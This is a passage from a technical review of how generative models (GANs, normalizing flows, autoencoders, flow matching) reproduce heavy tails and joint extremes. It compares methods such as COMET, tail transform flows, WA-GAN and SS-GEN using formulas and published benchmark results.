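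| z | Exact value | Line on original scale | Shortfall | Line on log scale | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 178 | 72 | 6 | 141 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1,868 | 117 | about 250 | 726 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 31,800 | 161 | about 39,000 | 3,750 | 72 |

The shortfalls on the log scale are the same for every α, because a different α only stretches or shrinks that scale.

### A generator that stays inside the transformed range

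All the transforms in this section are increasing, so they preserve the order of values. A generated value exceeds the training maximum only if the network's output exceeds the transformed training maximum. If it never does, the part of the inverse transform beyond that point goes unused, however well the tail is fitted.

The ideal denoiser for a finite sample returns weighted averages of the training points. If those points are log 10, log 12 and log 40, no average exceeds log 40, so the exponential of the output never exceeds 40. The log transform leaves this limit in place and changes only how far beyond the training data the network must extrapolate. The table gives this distance for 1,000 training values from a Pareto distribution with α = 2.

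| Scale | Typical training maximum | One-in-a-million value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 1,000 |
| Logarithm | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Uniform | 0.9993 | 0.999999 |

A network that continues its trend slightly past the data on the log or Gaussian scale can produce very large values on the original scale. But a small overshoot is not evidence that the tail is correct, because an output 0.1 above the training maximum on the log scale is 10.5% above the maximum on the original scale, whatever the tail index of the data.

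The uniform scale maps everything beyond the training maximum into the last 0.0007 of the interval, so a tiny error there can remove the whole tail or create a false one. Computer arithmetic also limits the tail, because it rounds numbers very close to 1 to exactly 1. In single precision, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24). For a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and minimum 1, this corresponds to 4,096, and the next possible output is infinity.

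### A fitted tail for each variable

McDonald, Tan and Luo (2022), in *COMET Flows*, fit each variable's distribution before training the network. They smooth the data in the middle with a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on every data point, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to each tail. If v is the value at a high probability level b, such as 99%, the transform above v is

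u = b + (1 − b)·(1 − (1 + ξ(x − v)/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

This turns every value x into a number u between 0 and 1. The function y = log(u/(1 − u)) then stretches that interval over the whole line, and a normalizing flow learns to map the resulting vectors to Gaussian noise. To generate data, the user runs all the steps backwards. The last one is

x = v + (σ/ξ)·(((1 − b)/(1 − u))^ξ − 1)

for u above b. Unlike the empirical transforms that cap the output at the training maximum, this formula has no upper limit.

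For large y, 1 − u is close to e^(−y), so x grows like e^(ξy). If the flow reproduced the uniform distribution of u exactly, y would have an exponential tail of rate 1, and x would have shape parameter ξ. But with Gaussian noise and a Lipschitz flow, y has a Gaussian-type tail. Hickling and Prangle prove that the output then lacks a power-law tail, whatever ξ the user fitted. When y is exactly Gaussian, the tail of x is lognormal. They suggest Laplace noise instead because its tails are exponential, but its density has a kink at the centre.

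McDonald and colleagues compared COMET with flows that use Gaussian or Student-t noise. They trained the models on 200,000 synthetic points with eight variables, where a random 5% of the points had tails with ξ = 1. On held-out data, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −9.6 for COMET, 7.0 for the best flow with Student-t noise and 7.5 for Gaussian noise. On climate simulations with ten variables and about 41,000 training points, the scores were −6.7, 10.6 and 11.0, in the same order.

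These gaps are weak evidence about heavy-tailed noise. The Student-t flows had fixed indices of 16, 32 or 64, so their noise was far lighter-tailed than the synthetic data, whose index is 1. COMET also led by a similar margin on two standard benchmarks, POWER and GAS, which McDonald and colleagues describe as probably free of heavy tails. On POWER, COMET scored −11.0, compared with 5.5 for the best Student-t flow. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from fitting the bulk of each variable separately.

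Other methods also model individual variables separately from their dependence. The emulator in *Modelling and simulating spatial extremes* (2021) uses extreme value theory for the variables and a GAN for the dependence. *Simulation of Multivariate Extremes* (2025) describes HTGAN, which uses estimated tail indices to put every variable on a Pareto scale with α = 1. It then trains a GAN with heavy-tailed noise on that scale and converts the output back. Combining the transformation with heavy-tailed noise avoids the lognormal problem, because the noise already has the right kind of tail on the transformed scale.

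### A final layer that makes a Gaussian tail heavy

Hickling and Prangle's tail transform flow (TTF) keeps Gaussian noise and adds one last layer to a normalizing flow. For a positive input z, the layer computes

R(z) = μ + (σ/ξ)·(q(z)^(−ξ) − 1),

where q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is further from zero than z. Negative inputs give the mirror image, with their own ξ. The formula is the quantile function of a generalised Pareto distribution, evaluated at the exceedance probability q(z). With μ = 0, σ = 1 and ξ = 0.5, an input of 3 becomes 36 and an input of 5 becomes 2,639.

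For large z, R grows like exp(ξz²/2), apart from slower factors, whereas the inverse transform in COMET grows only like exp(ξy). The square in R's exponent cancels the square in the Gaussian density, which leaves a power-law tail. The layer also computes q(z) directly with the standard complementary error function, so it avoids the rounding near 1.

The layers before the last one can still change the tail index. Hickling and Prangle prove that if the input to the last layer has a Gaussian tail with standard deviation s, the output has shape parameter ξs². The probability that the input exceeds z falls roughly like exp(−z²/(2s²)), which is exp(−z²/2) raised to the power 1/s². Because exp(−z²/2) corresponds to x^(−1/ξ) on the output scale, the probability that the output exceeds x falls roughly like x^(−1/(ξs²)). With ξ = 0.5 and s = 1.1, the output's shape parameter is 0.605.

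The layer cannot produce an exactly Gaussian tail, though Hickling and Prangle found that ξ = 0.001 works well enough for light-tailed variables. It excludes negative ξ, so it cannot represent a finite upper limit. It also reshapes the bulk of the distribution, and the rest of the flow has to compensate.

The table gives Hickling and Prangle's average negative log-likelihoods on test data. The synthetic data have 2,000 training points and 50 variables, all but one of which are independent Student-t variables with index α. For these data, scores are per variable, and methods with a fixed index use the true value. The S&P 500 data are daily returns of 300 stocks with 1,292 training days, and the climate data have 412 variables.

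| Method | Synthetic, α = 0.5 | Synthetic, α = 1 | Synthetic, α = 2 | S&P 500 | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | unstable | unstable | 2.02 | 334.0 | −2,102 |
| Student-t noise, fixed index | 5.22 | 2.62 | 1.98 | 323.0 | −2,121 |
| Student-t noise, trained index | 7.49 | 2.65 | 1.99 | 321.8 | −2,113 |
| COMET | 3.74 | 2.55 | 1.97 | 324.4 | −2,119 |
| TTF, fixed ξ | 3.68 | 2.54 | 1.98 | 314.8 | −2,091 |
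| TTF, trained ξ | 3.68 | 2.54 | 1.98 | 317.6 | −2,214 |

Transforming the data clearly beats heavy-tailed noise when α is 1 or less, where even the mean is infinite. At α = 2 the methods are nearly equal. On the S&P 500, where the estimated tail index averages 4.8, the best TTF score beats the best Student-t noise score by 7, or about 0.02 per stock.

COMET's likelihood scores nearly match TTF's on the synthetic data, although its far tail has the wrong form. Hickling and Prangle suggest that this is because a lognormal tail resembles a generalised Pareto tail over the range of the data. The likelihood barely depends on the tail beyond that range, so these scores cannot show which method extrapolates better.

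A TTF with Student-t noise, which combines both remedies, scored 2.35 at α = 2, worse than an ordinary flow with Gaussian noise. Hickling and Prangle suspect that two sets of tail parameters are harder to train. The combination also produces the wrong tail in principle, because the last layer turns a power-law input into a tail heavier than any power law.

### Learning the exponent instead of the value

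Allouche, Girard and Gobet introduced EV-GAN in 2022. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, it starts from the premise that ReLU networks poorly approximate the unbounded quantile function of a heavy-tailed distribution. EV-GAN therefore trains the network to produce a bounded function, and a formula then recovers the quantiles from it.

The idea is easiest to see for a single variable with values above 1. Let Q(u) be its quantile function, and define

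T(u) = log Q(u) / log(1/(1 − u)).

For a Pareto variable with minimum 1, T(u) equals ξ for every u. For other heavy tails, it approaches ξ as u approaches 1. The network learns T, and the generator draws a uniform number u and returns (1/(1 − u))^T(u). If the learned T is Lipschitz and T(1) is positive, the output has a power-law tail with shape parameter T(1). Uniform noise works here because the formula outside the network is unbounded.

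The distribution with P(X > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−2) has ξ = 0.5. Between its 99% quantile and its one-in-a-million value, Q rises from 18 to 1,998, while T falls only from 0.63 to 0.55. If a network learns T up to the 99.9% quantile, where it is 0.60, and keeps it constant from there, the generated one-in-a-million value is about 3,750, almost twice the true one. A network with a moderate slope can hardly avoid keeping T nearly constant there, because the whole remaining tail lies in the last thousandth of the input interval. The learned function's value at u = 1 is still an extrapolation, even though the function is bounded.

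*Simulation of Multivariate Extremes* reports that EV-GAN, which uses a one-layer ReLU network, outperforms a standard GAN.

### Flow matching on a log scale

Pachebat's method uses the transform φ(x) = sign(x)·log(1 + |x|), which also works for negative values and barely changes values near zero. After generation, the inverse sign(y)·(e^|y| − 1) restores the original scale. The method first computes a Hill estimate of α for each variable and uses it only to decide whether to transform that variable. It transforms those with an estimate below 4, since a logarithm would distort light-tailed variables for no benefit.

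Pachebat calls the mechanism tail annealing, after the way the tail changes between data and noise. Flow matching trains on mixtures a·φ(X) + b·Z, where Z is Gaussian and a falls from 1 to 0 as b rises from 0 to 1. For large positive values, this mixture corresponds to

X^a · e^(bZ)

on the original scale. If X is Pareto with shape parameter ξ, then X^a is Pareto with shape parameter aξ, and multiplying by the lognormal factor e^(bZ) does not change the shape parameter. For data with α = 2, the index is 4 when a = 0.5 and 20 when a = 0.1, so the tail gets gradually lighter. Without the transform, the mixture aX + bZ keeps an index of 2 until a reaches zero.

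Pachebat compared the method with TTF and with a flow whose Student-t noise has a trained index. Each training set had 10,000 points with 10 to 100 variables. 70% of the variables were Pareto-tailed in both directions, and the rest were Gaussian. The error is the Wasserstein distance, which for one variable is the average gap between generated and real quantiles. The table shows the results for the heaviest tails, α = 1.5. A run is classed as failed if its error exceeded 1.

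| Method | Median error, 10 variables | Median error, 100 variables | Failed runs, 10 variables | Failed runs, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log transform | 0.52 | 0.53 | 14% | 2% |
| Student-t noise | 0.53 | 3.32 | 8% | 59% |
| TTF, trained ξ | 0.76 | 0.92 | 32% | 46% |
| TTF, fixed ξ | 1.15 | 1.05 | 58% | 54% |

The log transform was much more reliable in high dimensions, but Student-t noise failed less often with 10 variables. The differences shrank with lighter tails. For α = 2.5 and 10 variables, the median errors were 0.080 for the log transform, 0.083 for TTF with trained ξ and 0.088 for Student-t noise. On daily returns of five industry portfolios from 1963 to 2023, with an estimated α of 3.7, Student-t noise was slightly better than the log transform.

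The highest quantile that Pachebat scored separately was 99.9%. With 10,000 training points, about ten training values of each variable lie above it, so the benchmark mostly tests the tail within the training range. The missing power law would matter further out. The log transform also needs no numerical value for ξ, but the network still has to learn the rate of the exponential tail on the log scale from the same few large observations.

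### Errors in the tail index, and whether to train it

When a method fits ξ in advance, an error in the estimate biases all the generated extremes in the same direction, as a wrong noise index does. But here the network can correct some of the error, because it trains on data transformed with the same wrong ξ. If the estimate is too high, the transform compresses the large values too much, and the network learns to produce them that way, so the two errors cancel within the training range. With TTF they can cancel even in the far tail. If the last layer uses ξ = 0.6 and the data have ξ = 0.5, an input with a standard deviation of 0.91 gives the right index, since 0.6 × 0.91² is about 0.5. Heavy-tailed noise cannot be corrected this way, because rescaling it leaves its index unchanged. But the network can also produce the wrong tail index when ξ is correct, and the training data contain little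 information about which is happening.

The alternative is to train ξ together with the network. On Hickling and Prangle's synthetic data, this gave the same likelihoods as fixing ξ at its true value. The learned values of ξ differed somewhat from the true ones, apparently to compensate for the other layers. Training ξ scored better than fixing it at an estimate on three of four real datasets. Part of that advantage may come from flexibility, since the fixed estimates forced both tails of a variable to have the same ξ.

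Fixing ξ worked better in variational inference, where the generator learns from a formula for the density instead of from data. Hickling and Prangle measured how efficiently the generated values, after reweighting, could replace draws from the target, with 1 as a perfect score. For 50 variables and α = 1, TTF scored 0.75 with fixed ξ and 0.57 with trained ξ, while neither version with Student-t noise exceeded 0.08. However, the fixed values were the true ones, which users rarely know. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) uses the same layer with estimated values for each component of a mixture.

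Models with the same likelihood can also generate very different data. Pachebat repeated the synthetic test with 50 variables and α = 2, and both versions of TTF had a negative log-likelihood of 2.01 per variable. But the average Wasserstein error was 0.74 with fixed ξ and 70 with trained ξ. The standard error of the second average was 65, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of it. In Pachebat's larger benchmark, training ξ gave the lower median error for every combination of tail index and dimension in the main comparison. At α = 2 with 100 variables, however, 12% of the runs with trained ξ failed, compared with 4% with fixed ξ. Training ξ therefore seems to work better in a typical run but to fail badly more often, at least in high dimensions.

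A fixed ξ also makes the uncertainty easier to examine. With a separately fitted tail, as in COMET, a user can change ξ in the inverse transform without retraining the network or altering the bulk of the output. In the earlier example with 50 exceedances, the user could generate the data once with ξ = 0.36 and once with ξ = 0.64, the ends of the 95% interval.

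## How are several variables made extreme together?

A generator can give every variable the right tail and still produce joint extremes at the wrong rate. Suppose each of two insurance portfolios exceeds a certain loss on one day in 1,000. With the same individual tails, both portfolios exceed it on the same day once in a million days if their losses are independent, but once in 1,000 days if their losses always move together.

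Dependence also changes the tail of the total. For two independent Pareto losses with α = 4 and minimum 1, a very large total almost always comes from one of them, so P(total > x) is about 2x^(−4). If the two losses are always equal, each needs to exceed only x/2, and the probability is 16x^(−4), eight times as high. With α = 2, the probability for equal losses is only twice that for independent ones.

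Lhaut, Rootzén and Segers (2025), in *Wasserstein-Aitchison GAN for angular measures of multivariate extremes*, combined the shares of real mining and coal companies into one portfolio and simulated its extreme losses. Simulating the two industries independently, each with its own fitted tail, underestimated the portfolio's risk compared with a model that included their dependence.

### Do extremes keep coinciding?

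Suppose each of two variables has a level that it exceeds with probability p, and χ(p) is the chance that one variable exceeds its level given that the other does. Engelke and colleagues distinguish two cases by the limit of χ(p) as p shrinks to zero. If the limit is positive, the variables are asymptotically dependent, and their extremes keep coinciding however high the level. If it is zero, they are asymptotically independent, and the chance that one is extreme when the other is falls to zero as the level rises.

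A copula describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual tails. The Gaussian copula has the dependence of a joint Gaussian distribution and is asymptotically independent for any correlation ρ below 1. The logistic (or Gumbel) copula is asymptotically dependent. The table gives χ(p) for two Gaussian copulas and one logistic copula. The logistic copula and the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.71 have the same rank correlation, a Kendall's tau of 0.5.

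| p | Gaussian, ρ = 0.71 | Gaussian, ρ = 0.92 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 62% |
| 1% | 27% | 59% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 49% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| One in a million | 4% | 31% | 59% |

A generator can draw correlated Gaussian variables and convert each to an exact Pareto variable. Each variable then has the correct tail, but joint extremes become too rare if the data are asymptotically dependent.

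The last two columns agree at the 1% level but differ at more extreme levels. In a sample of 10,000, about ten values of each variable exceed the 0.1% level. On average, the other variable is also extreme in about five of those ten cases under the Gaussian copula and six under the logistic one. This difference is far too small to detect.

### Radius and angle

The usual model for asymptotically dependent data starts by putting all variables on the same scale. If F is the cumulative distribution function of a variable X, then V = 1/(1 − F(X)) follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The value that X exceeds once in 100 draws becomes 100.

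The radius R is the sum of the V's, and the angle W is the vector of their shares in that sum. For example, V = (300, 100) has a radius of 400 and an angle of (0.75, 0.25). For several variables, regular variation means that as the threshold t grows,

P(R > st and W in B | R > t) → (1/s)·Φ(B)

for every s above 1 and almost any set of angles B. Φ is a fixed distribution of angles. Far out, the radius therefore follows a Pareto distribution and is independent of the angle. Φ can take almost any form, but with d variables each share must average 1/d, because all the V's have the same distribution.

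To generate an extreme data point, a program draws an angle from Φ and a radius from a Pareto distribution, multiplies them, and converts each entry of the result back to its variable's original scale using that variable's fitted tail. A network has to learn only Φ, whose values lie in a bounded set, so the Lipschitz limit on the tail of the network's output no longer matters.

Scaling also makes extrapolation possible, because moving an event outwards by a factor of ten on the Pareto scale makes it ten times rarer. For example, if two variables both exceed their 1% levels in 0.59% of the data, they should both exceed their 0.1% levels 0.059% of the time.

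If all variables have the same tail index α, converting them to the Pareto scale is unnecessary. The radius of the original data then has a power-law tail with index α.

### Heavy-tailed noise gives only a few directions

*A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (Lafon, Naveau and Fablet, 2023) proved that heavy-tailed input noise, the remedy in Pareto GAN, severely restricts joint extremes. If a ReLU network with non-negative outputs receives n independent heavy-tailed noise variables, the distribution of the directions of its output vectors, in the limit as their magnitude grows, is concentrated on at most n points.

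Independent heavy-tailed variables are rarely extreme together. When the noise vector is very long, one entry is usually far larger than the others, so the vector lies close to one of the coordinate axes. Far enough out along each axis, a ReLU network is linear and its output moves in a single direction. Each noise variable therefore contributes at most one direction. The proof assumes positive noise, and noise that takes both signs could add a second direction per variable.

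With 100 noise variables, 100 directions might approximate a smooth distribution of angles well enough for some purposes. Noise with a shared scale is not limited to a finite number of directions. For example, the extremes of the Student-t noise in t-EDM point in every direction.

### Two autoencoders for river floods

Lafon and colleagues generate the radius and the angle with separate variational autoencoders. The radius autoencoder draws a noise variable Z from an inverse-gamma distribution, which has a power-law tail with index α. It then draws the radius from a gamma distribution whose scale grows in proportion to Z when Z is large. This resembles multiplying Z by an independent variable with a lighter tail, which leaves the tail index unchanged. The user can fix α or train it with the network.

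The second autoencoder generates the angle from Gaussian noise and the radius r. The radius enters only as 1/(1 + r), which tends to zero as r grows, so the distribution of angles converges to a limit, as regular variation requires. Setting this input to zero gives draws from the limiting distribution.

They tested the method on 50 years of daily flows at five stations on the upper Danube. They trained it on every 25th day, 730 in all, and held out the other 17,486 days for testing. The table shows how often three, four or all five stations exceeded their 99% levels on the same day.

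| Stations above their 99% level | Training data | Test data | Two autoencoders | Pareto GAN | Standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 0.48% | 0.22% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| Four | 0 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0 |

The pair of autoencoders produced joint floods that were absent from its training data, at between 46% and 72% of the rate in the test data. Pareto GAN gave joint floods the same frequency at three stations as at four. Lafon and colleagues found the same match every time they repeated the experiment, at the 90% level and above, and they attribute it to the small number of directions.

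The test rates are less certain than the number of days suggests. The five-station figure corresponds to about 44 days, which may come from only a few floods because floods last for days. The comparison also mixes errors in dependence with errors in the single-variable tails, because a model whose flows are all slightly too low will exceed every level too rarely. The trained tail index was 4.5, whereas an earlier study of the summer months, when the heaviest rain falls, estimated about 3.5.

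### Methods that treat the variables one at a time first

Rivers in one basin may have similar tails, but many datasets mix variables whose tails differ. evtGAN, the emulator of spatial extremes that Boulaguiem and colleagues published in 2022, fits a separate generalised extreme value distribution to the block maxima at each point on a map. It uses these distributions to convert the maxima to a scale from 0 to 1, then trains a convolutional GAN, a type suited to images and maps, on the converted data. It uses the same distributions to convert the generated maps back to the original scale.

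Lhaut and colleagues note that the network in evtGAN does not use the theory of joint extremes, which matters beyond the range of the data. On the 0-to-1 scale, two variables that both exceed their 0.1% levels lie in a corner square with sides of 0.001. If the learned density never exceeds some bound c, the probability of landing in that square is at most c × 10⁻⁶, so χ(0.001) is at most 0.001c, and this bound keeps shrinking at higher levels. Extremes can keep coinciding only if the density grows without limit in the corner, where the network has little data to learn from.

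The method of Lhaut and colleagues, WA-GAN, uses the radius-and-angle model instead:

1. Convert each variable to the Pareto scale using ranks.
2. Keep the observations whose radius exceeds a threshold, and compute their angles.
3. Divide each entry of an angle by the geometric mean of all its entries and take logarithms. The entries of an angle must be positive and add up to 1, whereas these log-ratios only have to add up to zero. A change of coordinates removes that constraint too.
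4. Train a Wasserstein GAN on the new coordinates. Its discriminator returns an unlimited score instead of a probability, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1. Another penalty pushes the average share of each variable towards 1/d.
5. To generate a point, draw an angle and a Pareto radius, and keep the product only if at least one variable exceeds its own threshold. Convert entries above their thresholds with generalised Pareto fits and the others with the observed quantiles.

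Each variable can have its own ξ, and the network never sees the sizes of the original values, only their ranks.

### A convergence theorem and what it assumes

*An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) uses a simpler method called SS-GEN. It keeps the data on their original scale, estimates one tail index α for the radius with the Hill estimator, and trains any standard generator on the angles of points whose radius exceeds a threshold t. To produce a new point, it multiplies a generated angle by a Pareto radius that starts at t.

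They prove that this construction becomes exact far out. Let f be the true density of radius and angle. Let g equal f below the threshold, and above it let g be

P(R > t) · αt^α r^(−α−1) · h(w),

where h is the density of the angles above t. If the data density is regularly varying, the largest relative difference between f and g, over all radii and angles, tends to zero as t grows. The probabilities of sufficiently remote events then also have a vanishing relative error.

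However, the theorem assumes that α and h are known. It covers the error from replacing the true radius with a Pareto one, but not the errors from estimating α or training a network on a finite sample. For those, Gupta and Deo rely on the usual choice of threshold, which leaves more exceedances as the sample grows. The angles can then still be learned, even though the event of interest may be too rare to appear in the sample.

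### Are a hundred angles enough?

If 1% of 10,000 observations exceed the threshold, 100 angles are available for training. A sample of this size contains on average 0.01 cases of a one-in-a-million event. Given that the radius exceeds the threshold, this event has a probability of one in 10,000, and the Pareto formula has to extrapolate that far beyond the threshold.

How far 100 angles go depends on the event. Suppose it is a total loss above u, and let ℓ(w) be the total for a point with angle w and radius 1. For a high enough u,

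P(total > u) = 0.01 × the average of (t·ℓ(W)/u)^α over the angles.

Every angle with a positive total contributes to the average, although none of the 100 observations came near u. If the standard deviation of the contributions is about equal to their mean, the average over 100 angles has a relative standard error of 10%. The error in α matters more. Its relative standard error is also about 10% with 100 exceedances, but a 10% error in α changes the probability by a factor of 2.5 over a 10,000-fold extrapolation.

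The probability of an event that only a few directions can reach is much harder to estimate. If 1% of angles make all ten variables large together, a sample of 100 angles has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of them. The estimate then depends on how the network fills the gap. In ten dimensions an angle has nine free coordinates, and splitting each in two gives 512 cells for 100 points. In a hundred dimensions an angle has 99 free coordinates, almost as many as there are angles in the sample, and there are 4,950 pairs of variables. One can still estimate χ for any one pair from 100 exceedances with a standard error of about 0.05, but the sample can't determine how all the variables combine.

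In their main test, Gupta and Deo obtained 100 angles from 1,000 ten-dimensional observations of a mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions. They estimated quantiles of a portfolio loss and the average loss beyond each quantile.

| Quantile level | True quantile | SS-GEN | True average beyond it | SS-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.48 | 2.55 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| 99% | 5.11 | 5.08 | 8.13 | 8.59 |
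| 99.9% | 11.92 | 13.03 | 18.66 | 21.85 |

The estimates are medians over 1,000 repetitions. At the 99.9% level, 95% of the estimates of the average lay between 12.8 and 37.3. This range is too narrow because Gupta and Deo trained the network only once. One observation in 1,000 should exceed the 99.9% quantile, so the test only reaches the edge of the sample, far short of the 10,000-fold extrapolation described above.

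Another test examined one portfolio's losses when an overlapping portfolio's loss exceeded its 99% quantile. With 1,000 observations, the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions averaged 0.058 for SS-GEN, 0.151 for a fitted multivariate Student-t distribution and 0.270 for the few raw observations that met the condition. Neither baseline combines the 100 observed angles with new Pareto radii. Doing so would extrapolate in the same way without a network, so the test does not show what the network adds.

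In 20 dimensions, preliminary results show that accuracy depends on the number of angles. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the 95% quantile of the loss was off by 12% and the average loss beyond that quantile by 23%. Lowering the threshold to the 80th percentile, which doubles the number of angles, reduced these errors to 1% and 7%.

### Buying more angles with a lower threshold

Lhaut and colleagues train on more angles because they set the threshold differently. From 10,000 training points, they keep those with a radius above 100. Since P(R > t) is roughly d/t, this gives about 1,000 angles in ten dimensions and 5,000 in 50. But in 50 dimensions, a point with every variable at its median (V = 2) already has a radius of 100. About half the sample then counts as extreme, and the network mostly learns the dependence of ordinary values.

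They compared WA-GAN on logistic data with HTGAN, which uses heavy-tailed noise, and GPGAN, a GAN that combines generalised Pareto fits with a discriminator on the original scale. Their dependence score is the average relative error in the extremal coefficients of pairs and triples of variables. For a pair, this coefficient is 2 − χ, where χ is the limiting chance in the logistic column of the first table. At a Kendall's tau of 0.5, the scores were:

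| Variables | WA-GAN | HTGAN | GPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

An error of 1.8% in a pair's coefficient corresponds to estimating a χ of 0.59 as 0.56 or 0.61. WA-GAN had the best score in eight of the nine combinations of dimension and strength of dependence. Lhaut and colleagues suggest that its error was smallest in 50 dimensions because all pairs in the simulation had the same dependence, which is rare in real data.

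On 30 industry portfolios, with 7,000 training days, WA-GAN again had the best dependence score, at 1.8% against 2.6% for HTGAN and 4.3% for GPGAN. However, GPGAN's generated losses were closer to the test losses, with a Wasserstein distance of 8.5 against 11.9 for WA-GAN. Lhaut and colleagues typically tried around 2,000 network settings per dataset, which few users could do.

### Which generator suits angles best?

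Wessel, Murphy-Barltrop and Simpson (2025), in *A comparison of generative deep learning methods for multivariate angular simulation*, tested a GAN, two normalizing flows and flow matching on angles alone. Their baseline was a mixture of 100 von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are roughly Gaussian bumps on a sphere. The 60 test settings combined five copulas, light or heavy single-variable tails, 5 or 10 dimensions, and 1,000 to 100,000 training points.

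The methods were scored with a version of the continuous ranked probability score for angles. In five dimensions, the networks beat the baseline in only 4 of 120 comparisons, but every score was within 1.5% of the baseline's, and this score is known to respond weakly to errors in dependence. On data with independent groups of variables, plots showed that the baseline assigned clearly wrong probabilities to combinations of positive and negative values, while several networks did well. The GAN was the least reliable method, and both WA-GAN and the SS-GEN experiments rely on one.

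The results were similar for 271,704 hourly records of wind and waves off south-west England. Wessel and colleagues trained the models on a fifth of the records. They found that flow matching and one of the flows produced angles almost indistinguishable from those in the remaining records, while the baseline made visible errors. But they had shuffled the hours before splitting them, so most test hours were close in time to a training hour, and a model that partly copied its training data would also have done well.

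These tests used the angles of all observations, not only those with a large radius, and always included at least 1,000 angles. They therefore do not show which generator would do best with 100 angles. Wessel and colleagues trained each method on one dataset per setting, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

### When joint extremes fade

The radius-and-angle model fails for asymptotically independent data. On the Pareto scale, the largest points in such data have one huge entry and comparatively small others, so the angles drift towards the corners as the radius grows. In the limit, all the angles lie in the corners and the model has no joint extremes. At any usable threshold, however, some angles are still outside the corners. A generator trained on them keeps producing joint extremes at the same rate as the radius grows, although they should become rarer.

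Suppose the data follow the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.71, and the model reproduces the 27% chance at the 1% level exactly. It still uses 27% at the one-in-a-million level, where the true chance is 4%, so it generates joint extremes almost seven times as often as it should. With ρ = 0.92, the factor is about 1.9. These errors are on the cautious side for an insurer, but they could make a flood defence needlessly expensive.

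Lhaut and colleagues exclude asymptotic independence by assuming that no limiting angle has an entry of zero. But an earlier analysis they cite found that, in the data they use, extreme losses in the tobacco industry are asymptotically independent of those in the other industries. The generated angles for tobacco and textiles cluster near the axes, as the real ones do, but the model keeps them at the same distance from the axes at every radius. Gupta and Deo's theorem for heavy tails also excludes asymptotic independence, because the theorem requires a positive limiting density in every direction.

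The conditional extremes model, which Heffernan and Tawn introduced in 2004, allows dependence to weaken. It puts every variable on a scale with exponential tails (the Laplace scale) and describes the others when one variable X is large. Each of the others is approximately

aX + X^b · Z,

where Z is a random residual independent of X. Asymptotic dependence corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and a value of a below 1 gives asymptotic independence. For a Gaussian copula with positive correlation, a is ρ² and b is 1/2. With ρ = 0.71, when one variable reaches 10, a level that it exceeds once in 44,000 draws, the other is centred near 5, which it exceeds once in about 300. To simulate, one draws a large X, picks a residual from those in the data and applies the formula. The drawback is that each choice of conditioning variable gives a separate model, and the d models may contradict each other where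 several variables are extreme.

Geometric methods treat all variables together, on a scale with exponential tails. On this scale, the density in direction x falls roughly like exp(−t·g(x)) as the distance t grows. The gauge function g determines the shape that the data points approach when divided by log n, as the sample size n grows. For the Gaussian copula, g(1, 1) is 2/(1 + ρ), so if each of two variables exceeds its threshold with probability p, the probability that both do falls roughly like p^(2/(1+ρ)) as p shrinks. The exponent is 1.17 when ρ = 0.71, compared with 1 under asymptotic dependence.

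Here the radius depends on the angle even far into the tail. Wessel and colleagues describe simulation as drawing an angle, then drawing a radius from a tail fitted for that direction. In a related approach, SPAR, that tail is a generalised Pareto distribution whose threshold, scale and shape all vary with the angle. DeepGauge learns the radial threshold and the gauge function with neural networks, and *Generative modelling of multivariate geometric extremes using normalising flows* (2025) uses normalising flows in the same framework. This flexibility makes scarce data a bigger problem, because the model has to learn how fast the tail falls in every direction, and errors in that rate cause larger errors the further the model extrapolates.

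SS-GEN also has a version for light-tailed data, including Gaussian data, in which the radius depends on the direction. This version guarantees only that the ratio of the logarithms of the true and modelled probabilities tends to 1, which is much weaker than the guarantee for heavy tails. A model whose probabilities are always ten times too high would satisfy it, since the logarithm of 10 becomes negligible next to that of a very small probability. Gupta and Deo have not yet tested this version and only sketch how to estimate the direction-dependent rate it needs.

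## Can a generator be aimed at extremes or corrected after training?

The remedies described so far build the tail into the generator, through its noise, a transform or a separate radius. Other methods keep a standard generator and either change its training data or adjust its output afterwards.

### Training on an increasingly extreme sample

Ordinary training fails in the tail partly because so few training points lie there. In *ExGAN*, Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2020) gradually replace the training set with a more extreme one. The user first chooses a measure of severity, such as the total rainfall on a map. Each round then has three steps:

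1. Train a GAN on the current data.
2. Keep only the most severe share c of the remaining real maps.
3. Refill the dataset with generated maps, again keeping only the most severe share c of those the GAN produces.

With c = 0.75 and ten rounds, the final set represents the top 5.6% of days (0.75^10). Bhatia and colleagues trained on seven years of daily US rainfall maps, about 2,557 days, so their final set contained about 144 real maps and 2,413 generated ones.

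A conditional GAN trained on this set takes the desired total as an extra input. Training penalizes any gap between the requested and generated totals, which differed by 3% on average in the rainfall test.

Users usually have a probability in mind rather than a total. If one day in 1,000 exceeds some total in the original data, about one map in 56 should exceed it in the shifted set, because 0.001/0.056 is about 0.018. Bhatia and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the totals in the shifted set, use it to find the total with that exceedance probability, and request a map with that total from the generator.

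The extrapolation therefore depends on a tail fitted mostly to generated maps. If the GANs produce too few severe maps, the fitted tail is too light, and the shortfall carries over from each round to the next. The published algorithm also fits the distribution to the totals, whereas the limit theorem applies to excesses over a threshold.

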